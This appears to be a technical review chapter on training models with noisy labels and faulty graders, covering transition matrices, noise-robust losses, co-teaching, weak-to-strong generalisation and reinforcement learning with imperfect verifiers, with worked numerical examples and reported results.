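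Suppose the default leads staff to record 20 per cent of benign lesions as malignant and 40 per cent of malignant lesions as benign. If 90 per cent of the lesions that look like a certain photograph are benign, the probability that such a lesion is recorded as benign is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76. A classifier that fits the records perfectly will therefore give "benign" a probability of 0.76 instead of 0.9, but it will still choose benign, the more likely class.

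Label noise can change which label is most likely. If a lesion's true probability of being benign is p, its probability of being labelled "benign" is 0.8p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.4p, which exceeds one half whenever p is above 0.25. A lesion with p = 0.4 is more likely malignant than benign, yet 56 per cent of such lesions are labelled "benign". The same reversal happens for every p between 0.25 and 0.5. With equal flip rates ρ below one half, the probability of the label "benign" is ρ + (1 − 2ρ)p, which crosses one half exactly where p does, so the most likely label does not change.

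When each input has one correct label, noise is bounded exactly when T_ii(x) > T_ij(x) for every input x with correct label i and every other label j. With two classes, this means that every input's flip rate is below one half. Theorists often also require a fixed limit below one half that no input's flip rate exceeds. This is Massart noise, one of the models that Diochnos (2026) surveys in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*. The default on the form produces bounded noise, since 0.8 > 0.2 and 0.6 > 0.4. The reversal at p = 0.4 requires both unequal flip rates and real uncertainty about the correct label.

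Whether noise is bounded depends on how the errors are spread across classes as well as on the overall error rate. With ten classes and 45 per cent uniform noise, the correct label appears 55 per cent of the time and each wrong one 5 per cent. If all the errors go to a single other class, known as pair-flip noise, that wrong label appears 45 per cent of the time. With ten classes, uniform noise stays bounded up to an error rate of 90 per cent, but pair-flip noise only up to 50 per cent.

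Diochnos explains why learning can succeed under uniform noise with two classes. If each label is flipped with probability ρ, a classifier with true error e disagrees with the recorded labels at a rate of e(1 − ρ) + (1 − e)ρ = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e. For ρ below one half, this rate rises with e, so the classifier that best fits a large enough noisy sample is also the most accurate. But noise shrinks the differences between classifiers, so it takes more examples to tell them apart. With ρ = 0.2, for example, true errors of 5 and 10 per cent become disagreement rates of 23 and 26 per cent.

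### Why correct labels come first

A large network can fit every label it gets, including the wrong ones, but it usually fits the correct ones first. Suppose a training set contains 100 similar photographs of moles, 80 correctly labelled "benign" and 20 wrongly labelled "malignant". Early in training, the network has learned only broad features, so it treats all 100 alike. The 80 correct labels outweigh the 20 wrong ones and move its output towards "benign". As the loss on the 80 shrinks, they influence training less, while the losses on the 20 remain large. The network can reduce those losses only by learning details that distinguish each of the 20 photographs, which takes many more steps. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites experiments consistent with this, in which networks fitted simpler functions earlier in training.

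Moturu, Taati and Goldenberg (2026), in *LiNC*, measured the two phases on ten sets of medical images with uniform label noise. They trained an image classifier for 70 passes and recorded its best and final accuracy on correctly labelled test images. The results for DermaMNIST, a collection of skin-lesion images, are typical.

| Wrong training labels | Accuracy at the best pass | Accuracy at the last pass |
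|---|---|---|
| 10% | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 20% | 81.5% | 79.2% |
| 30% | 79.9% | 72.0% |
| 40% | 77.9% | 65.7% |
| 50% | 75.3% | 56.5% |

With half the labels wrong, the network scored only nine points lower at its best pass than with 10 per cent noise, but 28 points lower at the end. Stopping early would avoid most of this loss, although choosing the best pass requires a trusted set. The early phase also helps to find wrong labels, because the network's predictions differ from many of them at first. But this early learning harms the clinic when 80 of 100 similar photographs share a wrong label, because the network then learns the mistake first.

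### Correcting the loss with T

If engineers know T, they can keep the noisy labels and change what the program compares them with. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues described this method for deep networks in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2017). In its "forward" version it runs as follows:

1. The network outputs probabilities for the correct label, such as 0.9 for benign and 0.1 for malignant.
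2. The program uses T to turn these into probabilities for the recorded label, here 0.76 and 0.24.
3. It computes the cross-entropy between these and the recorded label.
4. After training, the engineers drop T and use the network's own output.

If the recorded label is "malignant", the loss is 1.43 instead of 2.30, because the calculation allows for some benign lesions being labelled malignant. With enough data and an invertible T, the average loss is lowest when the network outputs the true probabilities. This holds even for p between 0.25 and 0.5, where ordinary training leads to the wrong class.

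The method assumes that T is known and the same for all inputs of a class. Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* that estimating T accurately requires prior knowledge or a well-labelled subset. With K classes, T has K(K − 1) unknown rates, which is 2 for the clinic but 9,900 for 100 classes. Input-dependent noise is harder still to handle, because a single matrix would average the doctors' near-certain error on nails with their good record elsewhere.

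*Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels* (Lin, Liu and Zhou, 2026) replaces the matrix with a small network that takes both the recorded label and features of the image as input. Training this network requires pairs of noisy and correct labels for the same image, but the trusted set has only correct ones. A second output of the classifier therefore learns to imitate the noisy labels and predicts those the trusted images would have received. The correction network learns to turn these predictions back into the correct labels, then revises the labels in the rest of the training set. In the experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the trusted set had 5,000 of the 50,000 training images, or 1,000 in a harder test. A clinic with a few dozen checked photographs could not expect the same results, especially if none of the photographs showed a nail.

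### Losses that tolerate noise

Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a network that is confident and right can incur a very large loss from a single wrong label. A noise-tolerant loss limits this effect. The simplest is 1 − p, where p is now the probability that the network gives to the recorded label. Over all K possible labels, these losses always add up to K − 1. If ℓ is the loss on the correct label, the expected loss under uniform noise is

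(1 − ρ)ℓ + [ρ/(K − 1)] · (K − 1 − ℓ) = ρ + [1 − ρK/(K − 1)] · ℓ.

The noise adds a constant and rescales the rest, so the best classifier stays the best as long as ρ is below (K − 1)/K. Uniform noise also stops being bounded at this limit.

Networks learn slowly with this loss, however, because it gives little weight to examples they get badly wrong, including difficult ones with correct labels. Zhang and Sabuncu proposed a compromise in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (2018). Their loss is (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability the network gives the recorded label and q is between 0 and 1. It approaches cross-entropy as q nears 0 and equals 1 − p at q = 1. Each example's gradient is its cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^q. With q = 0.7, an example whose recorded label has probability 0.9 keeps 93 per cent of its cross-entropy gradient,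 and one at 0.1 keeps 20 per cent.

The guarantee for 1 − p assumes uniform noise, and the compromise loss keeps only part of that guarantee. Neither loss needs T or an estimate of the noise rate, so both are easy to try. Sun and colleagues report that models trained with such losses tend to learn too little and often fail when noise is heavy.

### Keeping the low-loss examples

Another defence discards suspicious examples. *Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known version:

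1. Two networks with different starting parameters compute their losses on every example in a batch.
2. Each selects the examples with the lowest losses.
3. Each trains on the examples that the other selected.
4. The share they keep starts at 100 per cent and falls over the first few passes to one minus the estimated noise rate, before memorisation takes hold.

The two networks exchange their selections because a single network would keep choosing examples that fit its own mistakes, which the other network is less likely to share.

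The method assumes that correct labels have lower losses and that engineers can estimate the noise rate. It also assumes roughly the same rate in every batch, which Sun and colleagues consider unrealistic. They add that a high loss can come from a wrong label, a difficult image or an image that belongs to none of the classes. For the clinic, the difficult images would include rare cancers, so the filter could remove correct labels where they are most valuable. Sun and colleagues' own method sets a separate threshold for each class and also keeps an example if its nearest neighbours look clean.

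### Holding on to early predictions

Early-learning regularisation keeps all the examples and is meant to stop the network from losing what it learned early in training. Liu, Niles-Weed and colleagues introduced it in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020). For each example, the program stores a running average t of the network's past predictions. It adds the term λ · log(1 − Σ p_c t_c) to the cross-entropy, where p_c and t_c are the current and average probabilities of class c. This term falls as the current prediction agrees more with the average.

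Suppose the average for a benign lesion mislabelled as malignant is 0.9 benign and 0.1 malignant, and the network currently predicts the same. Switching to 0.1 benign and 0.9 malignant to fit the wrong label would lower the cross-entropy by about 2.2. With λ = 3, it would raise the added term by about 4.5, so memorising the label would increase the total loss.

This uses confirmation bias, and it helps only if the early predictions are right where the labels are wrong. It needs neither T nor a noise rate. LiNC, by Moturu and colleagues, applies a similar idea but learns how much to trust each label. Its training target is α times the recorded label plus (1 − α) times the network's prediction, with a separate α for each example. Training lowers α when the loss on the recorded label exceeds the entropy of the prediction, a measure of the network's uncertainty. For example, if the network gives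 two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.33. A recorded label for the more likely class has a loss of 0.11, so α rises or stays high, while a label for the other class has a loss of 2.30, so α falls. After five passes, LiNC sorts the examples into clean, ambiguous and noisy groups and corrects only the noisy group.

On DermaMNIST with half the labels wrong, LiNC's accuracy at the last pass was 79.3 per cent, compared with 56.5 for ordinary training. But the correction can also reduce accuracy. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, with 10 per cent noise, LiNC finished at 91.5 per cent and ordinary training at 95.4. All these label errors were uniform, the kind that is easiest to detect in the early phase of training.

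### Noisy labels in the source domain

In domain adaptation, errors in the source labels can reach the target through the pseudo-labels. *Butterfly* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2020; first released in 2019) shows that an upper bound on the target error contains separate terms for source noise and wrong pseudo-labels, and that existing methods accounted for neither. The study tested standard methods on images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and computer-generated digits (SYND), with uniform noise of 5 to 70 per cent and pair-flip noise of 5 to 45 per cent. Their target accuracy dropped quickly as the noise increased.

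Their remedy uses four networks. One pair trains on the noisy source images together with pseudo-labelled target images, and the other pair trains on the pseudo-labelled target images alone. Within each pair, the networks exchange low-loss examples as in co-teaching. This exchange filters both the source labels and the pseudo-labels. A target image gets a pseudo-label when the two networks in the first pair agree on its label and at least one of them is confident.

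Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Robust domain adaptation with noisy and shifted label distribution*, argue that discarding mislabelled source images loses information about the boundaries between classes. Their method, Robust Self-training with Label Refinement (RSLR), relabels those images instead. Two labelling networks correct the source labels and give a target image a pseudo-label only when their predictions agree across a mildly altered and a strongly altered copy of the image. A separate network then learns the target task, with extra weight on rare classes.

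The table gives the percentage accuracy on the handwritten target digits. DAN makes the features of the two domains similar, while ATDA relies on pseudo-labels. The "two-step" method uses co-teaching to clean the source labels and then runs ATDA.

| Source noise | DAN | ATDA | Two-step | Butterfly | RSLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% uniform | 90.7 | 89.9 | 95.2 | 95.9 | 98.4 |
| 45% uniform | 89.3 | 87.5 | 92.0 | 95.0 | 98.5 |
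| 20% pair-flip | 90.2 | 56.0 | 95.4 | 95.3 | 98.4 |
| 45% pair-flip | 67.0 | 53.7 | 75.4 | 90.2 | 97.7 |

DAN's performance hardly fell under 45 per cent uniform noise, but it dropped by more than 20 points when the same share of errors went to a single wrong class. This fits the calculation above, in which the correct label leads by 50 points under uniform noise and by 10 when all errors go to one class. Cleaning the labels first worked about as well as Butterfly at 20 per cent noise but was 15 points worse at 45 per cent pair-flip noise, probably because too many wrong labels remained after cleaning.

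The gap between Butterfly and RSLR may not come from relabelling alone. Li and colleagues' figures for Butterfly match those of the original study, so they may not have rerun it with RSLR's image alterations. On Office-31, a set of photographs of office objects from three sources, RSLR averaged 85.6 per cent accuracy with 40 per cent of the source labels corrupted, against 83.6 for the next best method. With 80 per cent corrupted, RSLR averaged 50.0 per cent and the next best method 24.0. Even noise this heavy can be bounded, meaning that the correct label is still more common than any single wrong one. If the errors spread evenly over the 30 wrong classes, the correct label appears 20 per cent of the time and each wrong one less than 3 per cent.

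With only two classes, there is much less room for wrong labels. On product reviews with 45 per cent of the labels flipped, where guessing would give about 50 per cent accuracy, Butterfly reached 57.0 per cent when it adapted from books to kitchen goods, and the other methods reached 51 to 54 per cent.

### When the supervisor's errors form a pattern

A model that supplies labels makes the same mistake on similar inputs, so another model can learn the mistake as easily as the task. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this case at OpenAI as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small language model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and trained a much larger pretrained model on those labels. They scored the result by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

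(student − supervisor) / (student trained on correct labels − supervisor).

In one image experiment, the supervisor was right 56.6 per cent of the time. A student trained on the supervisor's labels was right 64.2 per cent of the time, and the same student trained on correct labels was right 74.9 per cent of the time. Training on the supervisor's labels therefore closed 7.6 points of the 18.3-point gap between the supervisor and the correctly trained student, or about 42 per cent.

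Students nearly always beat their supervisors, though by very different amounts. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered between about zero and over 40 per cent. They recovered about 10 per cent when predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer. If developers later train a chatbot on these predictions, errors in them become wrong rewards.

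Where the gap between the two models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell, as it does with random noise. But here the fall began before the student had seen any example twice, so it was learning to predict the supervisor rather than memorising individual labels. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap on the language tasks, but finding that moment requires correct labels.

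Burns and colleagues then varied the type of error while holding the supervisor's accuracy fixed. When they flipped labels at random, the student became much more accurate than its labels. When the supervisor was a simple classifier using some of the student's own features, the student could reproduce its errors exactly and hardly improved on it. When they added random flips to that supervisor's labels, the student removed the flips but kept the systematic errors, ending close to the supervisor's original accuracy. In the most extreme test, they wrote the supervisor's answer into every question, and the share of the gap recovered fell from around 0.2 to 0.002.

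So a student copies errors when it can easily express them using features it already has and trains long enough to learn them. Larger students in these experiments copied fewer errors, perhaps because pretraining taught them more about the task than about the quirks of small models. Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold for human supervisors, since models trained on human writing are probably good at predicting human mistakes.

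The standard defences did little against such errors, and generalised cross-entropy brought no improvement. A loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels, raised the median recovery on language tasks from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent for the smallest supervisor and largest student. The term works only if the student's initial predictions are more accurate than the labels, and it reached just 0.046 on average when the answer was written into the question.

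Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give the exact condition for a simple kind of student, one that finds the closest match to its labels among the functions it can represent. The supervisor's squared error is E_in + E_out, where E_in is the part that lies within those functions and E_out is the part that lies outside them. The student inherits all of E_in and filters out E_out, but it also has an error A from the part of the truth it cannot represent, so its total error is E_in + A. In their example, two supervisors have the same error, 5, but their students end up with errors of 3 and 6, so the second student is worse than its supervisor. One split that gives these figures is A = 2 with E_in = 1 in the first case and 4 in the second.

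Unlabelled data cannot show whether training on a supervisor's labels will reduce or increase error. Li and Cai construct two situations with identical inputs and identical supervisor outputs. Training on one supervisor's labels reduces the squared error by 3 in the first situation and increases it by 1 in the second. A set of examples with trusted labels can distinguish the two, and the number of labels needed to choose among supervisors depends on how the supervisors differ, not on the size of the student. The result applies only to students whose predictions are linear in their training labels, so it does not cover fine-tuned language models.

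Recent methods with the best results do use correct labels at some stage. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) use a separate set of labelled questions to train a small network to predict, from the supervisor's internal activity, whether its answer is right. They train the student only on the most trusted answers. With a supervisor that scored 43.1 per cent on general-knowledge questions, a student of 13 billion parameters improved from 73.8 to 80.9 per cent, compared with 74.7 when trained on unfiltered labels and 81.2 when trained on the same number of correct labels. Across eight pairs of models, the results were statistically indistinguishable from training on correct labels in five and better in one. The filter worked on new questions of the same format but got worse when the format changed, for example from multiple choice to chess.

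In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic had Claude agents search for better ways to predict preferences between chatbot answers. Two researchers had spent seven days tuning four known methods and recovered at most 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents reached 0.97 in five days. The agents saw no correct labels, but they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so correct labels still guided the search.

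One of the agents' methods, which recovered 0.78, amounts to estimating an input-dependent T(x). It models how the supervisor's error rates vary with features such as its confidence, and combines those rates with the student's own prediction by Bayes' rule. Suppose the student gives a lesion a 0.7 probability of being malignant and the doctors recorded "benign". If doctors record "benign" for 10 per cent of malignant lesions of that kind and 95 per cent of benign ones, the probability of malignancy falls to 0.07/(0.07 + 0.285), or about 0.20. If the lesion is under a nail, where they record "benign" for 90 per cent of malignant lesions, the probability stays at about 0.69, because the label carries almost no information. The correction therefore depends on the student's prediction being informative. When Wen and colleagues tried the method with Claude Sonnet 4 on production data, it gained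 half a point, which was within noise. They attribute this to the base model's own preferences being too weak on those data to correct the labels.

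## Reinforcement learning from a faulty grader

In supervised training, a wrong label pulls the model towards one wrong output. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and the grader only scores them, so a grading error affects training only if the model produces an answer that triggers it. In a common form, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an automatic check gives each answer a reward of 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it rejects it.

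A grader can reject a right answer (a false negative) or accept a wrong one (a false positive). Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of such errors and found that which kind is more common depends on what the grader checks. Programs that compare an answer with a key mostly err by rejecting right answers, because they may not recognise 0.5 as 1/2. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5 per cent were correct. Software tests mostly err by accepting wrong answers, because they cover only some cases. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, a rule-based checker had a false-negative rate of 10.4 per cent and no false positives. A language model doing the same job had a false-negative rate of 16.2 per cent and a false-positive rate of 33.6 per cent.

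### From verdicts to updates

Many developers use an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each question it runs as follows:

1. The model writes a group of answers, for example eight.
2. The grader gives each answer a reward r of 0 or 1.
3. The program computes each answer's advantage, which is r minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. It makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the advantage.

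If the grader accepts two answers out of eight, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433. Each accepted answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each rejected one −0.58. If the grader accepts all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

Most versions use two methods to restrain changes to the model. Clipping limits how much one round of updates can change the probability of a token (a word or piece of a word). The KL penalty, which some developers leave out, discourages large departures from the starting model.

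### When errors slow learning and when they reverse it

Because GRPO compares answers only within a group, a model can still learn from a grader that is wrong very often, provided the grader accepts a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) expressed this as an equation in *Rate or Fate?*. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of right answers the grader accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Their difference is J = TPR − FPR.

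A right answer gets an average reward of TPR and a wrong one gets FPR, so the average gap in reward is J = TPR − FPR. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, makes the gap in advantage J/σ.

Now let p be the probability that the model answers a question wrongly, and let a parameter z control it through p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A small rise in z changes the log-probability of a wrong answer by 1 − p and that of a right answer by −p, per unit of z. Weighting each by its frequency and its advantage gives the average push on z:

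p(1 − p) · (average advantage if wrong − average advantage if right) = −p(1 − p) · J/σ.

A change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. With a learning rate η, the share of wrong answers therefore follows

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · [p(1 − p)]²,

where σ = √(q(1 − q)) and q = TPR − Jp is the share of all answers that the grader accepts.

Everything on the right except J is positive, or zero at the extremes. Wrong answers therefore become rarer if J is positive, learning stalls if J is zero, and training makes the model worse if J is negative. The squared factor also slows progress on questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. At p = 1 the model makes no progress, because it never writes a right answer that the grader could reward.

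Suppose half the answers to a question are wrong and η is 0.1. A grader that accepts 80 per cent of right answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones has J = 0.7. It accepts 45 per cent of all answers, so σ is about 0.497. Then p falls by 0.1 × (0.7/0.497) × 0.0625, or 0.0088, per unit of time. A perfect grader would lower it by 0.0125. If the grader accepts 50 per cent of right answers and 60 per cent of wrong ones, J is −0.1 and p rises by about 0.0013.

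Rad and colleagues tested the threshold by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, on 10,239 Python programming problems. They treated the results of a full set of tests as correct and flipped them at random at chosen rates. Each run lasted 1,410 steps, with eight answers per group and no KL penalty, and they repeated each setting five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8 per cent of the validation problems at the first attempt.

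| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |

The sign of J correctly predicted whether the model would improve or get worse every time, and even a grader that rejected 70 per cent of right answers improved the model. The collapse at J = −0.1 is harder to reconcile with the equation, which predicts a slow decline when J is so close to zero. Rad and colleagues suggest that a failing model may write longer answers, which the software cuts off and scores as zero. This would add false negatives and lower J further.

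In the two runs at J = 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues link this to the speeds their theory predicts late in training, but by those speeds the run with no false negatives should have done better, and it did worse. The equation suggests another explanation for the early phase. When 87 per cent of answers are wrong, σ is about 0.19 in the run with only false negatives and 0.44 in the run with only false positives. Dividing by the larger σ makes learning less than half as fast.

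In the theory, random errors change how fast the model learns but not where it ends up, as long as J is positive. The experiment was too short to confirm this, since the noisy runs were still behind when it stopped. A KL penalty removes the guarantee, because training then settles where the reward balances the pull towards the starting model. If half the answers are wrong at the start and η is ten times the strength of the penalty, the same equation with the penalty added predicts that the share of wrong answers settles at about 7 per cent with a perfect grader and 14 per cent with the grader whose J is 0.7.

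### Correcting the reward

If engineers know how often the grader errs, they can adjust the rewards. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, write ρ0 for the false positive rate and ρ1 for the false negative rate. They replace each reward R with

(R − ρ0)/(1 − ρ0 − ρ1).

The denominator is J, which is 0.7 when ρ0 = 0.1 and ρ1 = 0.2. An accepted answer then gets a corrected reward of 0.9/0.7 = 1.286, and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.7 = −0.143. The grader accepts a right answer 80 per cent of the time, so the average corrected reward for a right answer is 0.8 × 1.286 − 0.2 × 0.143 = 1. It accepts a wrong answer 10 per cent of the time, so the average for a wrong answer is 0.1 × 1.286 − 0.9 × 0.143 = 0. A perfect grader would give the same averages.

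The correction assumes that J is positive, that the engineers know both rates, and that the rates depend only on whether an answer is right, like the entries of a class-dependent transition matrix. But real errors tend to cluster. Gupta and Joshi report that *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.53 between failures within groups of eight answers, although the shared difficulty of the question may explain part of it.

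Applying the correction before step 3 of GRPO has no effect. The correction multiplies every reward by one constant and adds another, and step 3 removes both. In the example with two accepted answers out of eight, the corrected rewards of 1.286 and −0.143 give the same advantages as before, 1.73 and −0.58. Cai and colleagues therefore insert the corrected values after that step.

When J is small, single verdicts swing the updates sharply, even though the averages are right. With ρ0 = 0.4 and ρ1 = 0.5, for example, the corrected rewards are 6 and −4. For such cases, Cai and colleagues offer a "forward" version that needs only ρ1. It weights accepted answers by ρ1 and rejected ones by ρ1 − 1, which gives 0.2 and −0.8 at the original rates. The average weight is then 0 for a right answer and −0.7 for a wrong one. Training makes wrong answers less likely, and right ones become more likely because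 the probabilities must sum to one.

In a test with a real rule-based checker, the researchers estimated ρ1 during training by having a small language model recheck a sample of rejected answers. Over six mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 41.1 per cent with the checker's raw verdicts and 43.1 with the forward correction. Using a language model as the only grader did much worse, lowering Llama-3.2-3B's average from 12.6 per cent before training to 8.7 after it.

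Cai and colleagues also violated their own assumptions by making the false negative rate depend on an answer's format, 5 per cent for some formats and 45 per cent for others, with a false positive rate of 20 per cent throughout. J was positive for both groups of formats, yet uncorrected training lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score from 20.3 to 17.6 per cent. The forward correction raised it to 31.9 per cent, though part of that gain may come from replacing GRPO's usual advantages rather than from the correction. The drop without correction also shows that a positive J is not enough to ensure learning when errors depend on an answer's format.

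### Gains from wrong rewards

Some models appear to improve even when the rewards carry no information about correctness. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and measured the change in its MATH-500 score.

| What the grader rewarded | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Agreement with the model's own majority answer | 27.1 |
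| Agreement with a wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Answers chosen at random | 21.4 |
| Correct formatting, whatever the answer | 13.8 |

A random reward has J = 0, so the equation predicts no improvement. Shao and colleagues trace the gain to clipping, which limits the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. If the limit allows a rise of 20 per cent, a token with probability 0.01 reaches it at 0.012, while a token with probability 0.9 can never reach it. Random rewards can therefore strengthen habits the model already has. One such habit in this model was to reason by writing code without running it, and the share of answers that did so rose from 65 to over 90 per cent. Random rewards produced little improvement in Llama 3 or in OLMo 2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI.

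Later work disputes this explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) concludes that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how concentrated the model's outputs are. Gupta and Joshi summarise an argument that the clipping effect is too small to carry a signal, and that some other models gain too. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that Llama gained from uninformative rewards on two kinds of logic puzzle, where it almost never reasoned in code before or after training, so a habit of writing code cannot explain those gains.

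Memorisation may also explain why wrong rewards improve scores. In a test that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem and reproduced the rest for 54.6 per cent of them, against 3.8 per cent for Llama 3.1. On a benchmark whose problems had not leaked into the training data, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the improvement from wrong rewards on older benchmarks to such leaks, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces it to particular layers of the network that switch the model from reasoning to recall. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several such papers, including this one, with official and standardised results for the same models, and found that the papers' baselines were often lower, which exaggerates any gain.

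### Checking the wrong labels

Rewarding agreement with a wrong answer produced almost as large a gain as rewarding agreement with the right one, but some of the answers labelled wrong were correct. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) examined 20 examples from the data set that Shao and colleagues had used and found that the supposedly wrong answer was correct in eight. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases the checking program had failed to recognise the key's answer written in another form.

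Zhu and Kang then used GPT-5 Pro to list every valid answer to each problem. They checked the supposedly wrong answers against these lists, first with a program and then with a language model, and inspected samples by hand. This removed 16.4 per cent of the data and left 12,769 problems with wrong keys.

After training on these wrong keys, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than after training on clean data. It scored 10.0 points lower on AIME problems and 8.5 lower on AMC problems, both from American mathematics competitions. The average drop grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10 per cent to 9.8 at 100 per cent. The model earned 149 per cent more reward on the wrong keys than on the clean ones, because the wrong keys came from its own earlier mistakes, which it could easily reproduce. Zhu and Kang describe this as a loop of confirmation bias.

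The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because they compare the trained model with different baselines. Shao and colleagues emphasise the improvement over the untrained model, while Zhu and Kang emphasise the shortfall against training on clean data. That shortfall on MATH-500 was 5 points in the original experiment and 9 with the cleaned set of wrong keys. With one attempt per question, the model still outscored the untrained model, by about as much as it did after training on formatting alone. With several attempts, it scored up to 6.1 points lower than the untrained model, so the training had narrowed the range of problems it could solve.

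Using random integers as answer keys did more damage, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting level. This is puzzling, because a key that the model almost never matches should produce almost no updates.

Zhu and Kang also tested five modified algorithms with half the answer keys wrong. None consistently improved on ordinary GRPO, and all remained 3.1 to 7.3 points behind training on clean data. One of the five was Cai and colleagues' forward correction, which Zhu and Kang supplied with the true noise rates.

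Human errors had similar effects. The BIRD dataset pairs plain-English questions with SQL database queries. Zhu and Kang checked 600 of its training items and corrected 372. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original items than on the corrected ones.

### Why models differ in tolerance

How much noise a model can tolerate depends heavily on what it learned before reinforcement learning. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles. For each model, they kept only the problems it solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts. They then weakened the supervision in three ways.

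When trained on eight mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's training reward kept rising for about 300 steps, and its MATH-500 score rose by 29.7 points over that time. Llama-3.2-3B's reward levelled off after 55 steps, with a gain of 10.8 points. Llama needed at least 512 problems to improve substantially, whereas Qwen did almost as well in mathematics and science with eight as with 2,048.

Rahman and colleagues replaced a share of the answer keys with the wrong answer that the model gave most often. With up to 30 per cent of the keys wrong, most models performed nearly as well as with clean keys. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with 70 per cent wrong, but Llama in those subjects and Qwen on graph puzzles got worse once half or more were wrong. Llama's training reward in mathematics rose almost identically whatever the share of wrong keys, so the model was learning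 wrong answers about as easily as right ones.

In the third setting, which had no answer keys, one reward favoured answers the model was confident in, and it led to collapse in every case. A majority-vote reward helped only the Qwen models specialised in mathematics. On science questions, the general Qwen2.5-3B improved at first but collapsed after 500 steps.

Across the settings, models whose training reward levelled off quickly did worst. These models differed from the others in reasoning faithfulness, which Rahman and colleagues define as whether the written steps contain what is needed to justify the final answer and are consistent with it. A language model judged this. In mathematics, many of Llama's correct answers came with reasoning that did not support them, which suggests memorisation. A lack of exploration is an unlikely explanation, since Llama's answers in mathematics were more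 varied than Qwen's.

Faithfulness alone did not separate the models in the other subjects. Nearly all of them scored high in science, and Qwen and Llama were about equal on graph puzzles. The variety of a model's faithful answers was the measure that matched the results in all three subjects.

To test whether better preparation would help, the researchers trained some copies of the base Llama-3.2-3B model on a further 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. They then fine-tuned the copies on 43,500 problems, with either full reasoning or final solutions only, before starting reinforcement learning.

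| Preparation | Eight problems | 70% wrong keys | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| Full reasoning | Modest gain | No clear gain | Modest gain |
| Extra mathematics, then solutions only | No clear gain | Modest gain | No clear gain |
| Extra mathematics, then full reasoning | Largest gain | Largest gain | Largest gain |

Fine-tuning on full reasoning also made the model's answers more faithful and kept its reward rising for longer. Rahman and colleagues conclude that such fine-tuning is necessary and that extra mathematical text amplifies its effect. The results with wrong keys fit this conclusion less well, because the extra text alone helped a little, while fine-tuning on reasoning alone did not clearly help. The remedy also requires a lot of reliable data, since the researchers kept only reasoning that ended in a correct answer.

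### Wrong keys and random verdicts

Gupta and Joshi attribute much of the dispute to differences in the type of error, since a grader's random mistakes do less harm than wrong answer keys drawn from a model's own errors. Applying Rad and colleagues' equation to each question separately suggests why, but this is an inference that none of these studies tests directly.

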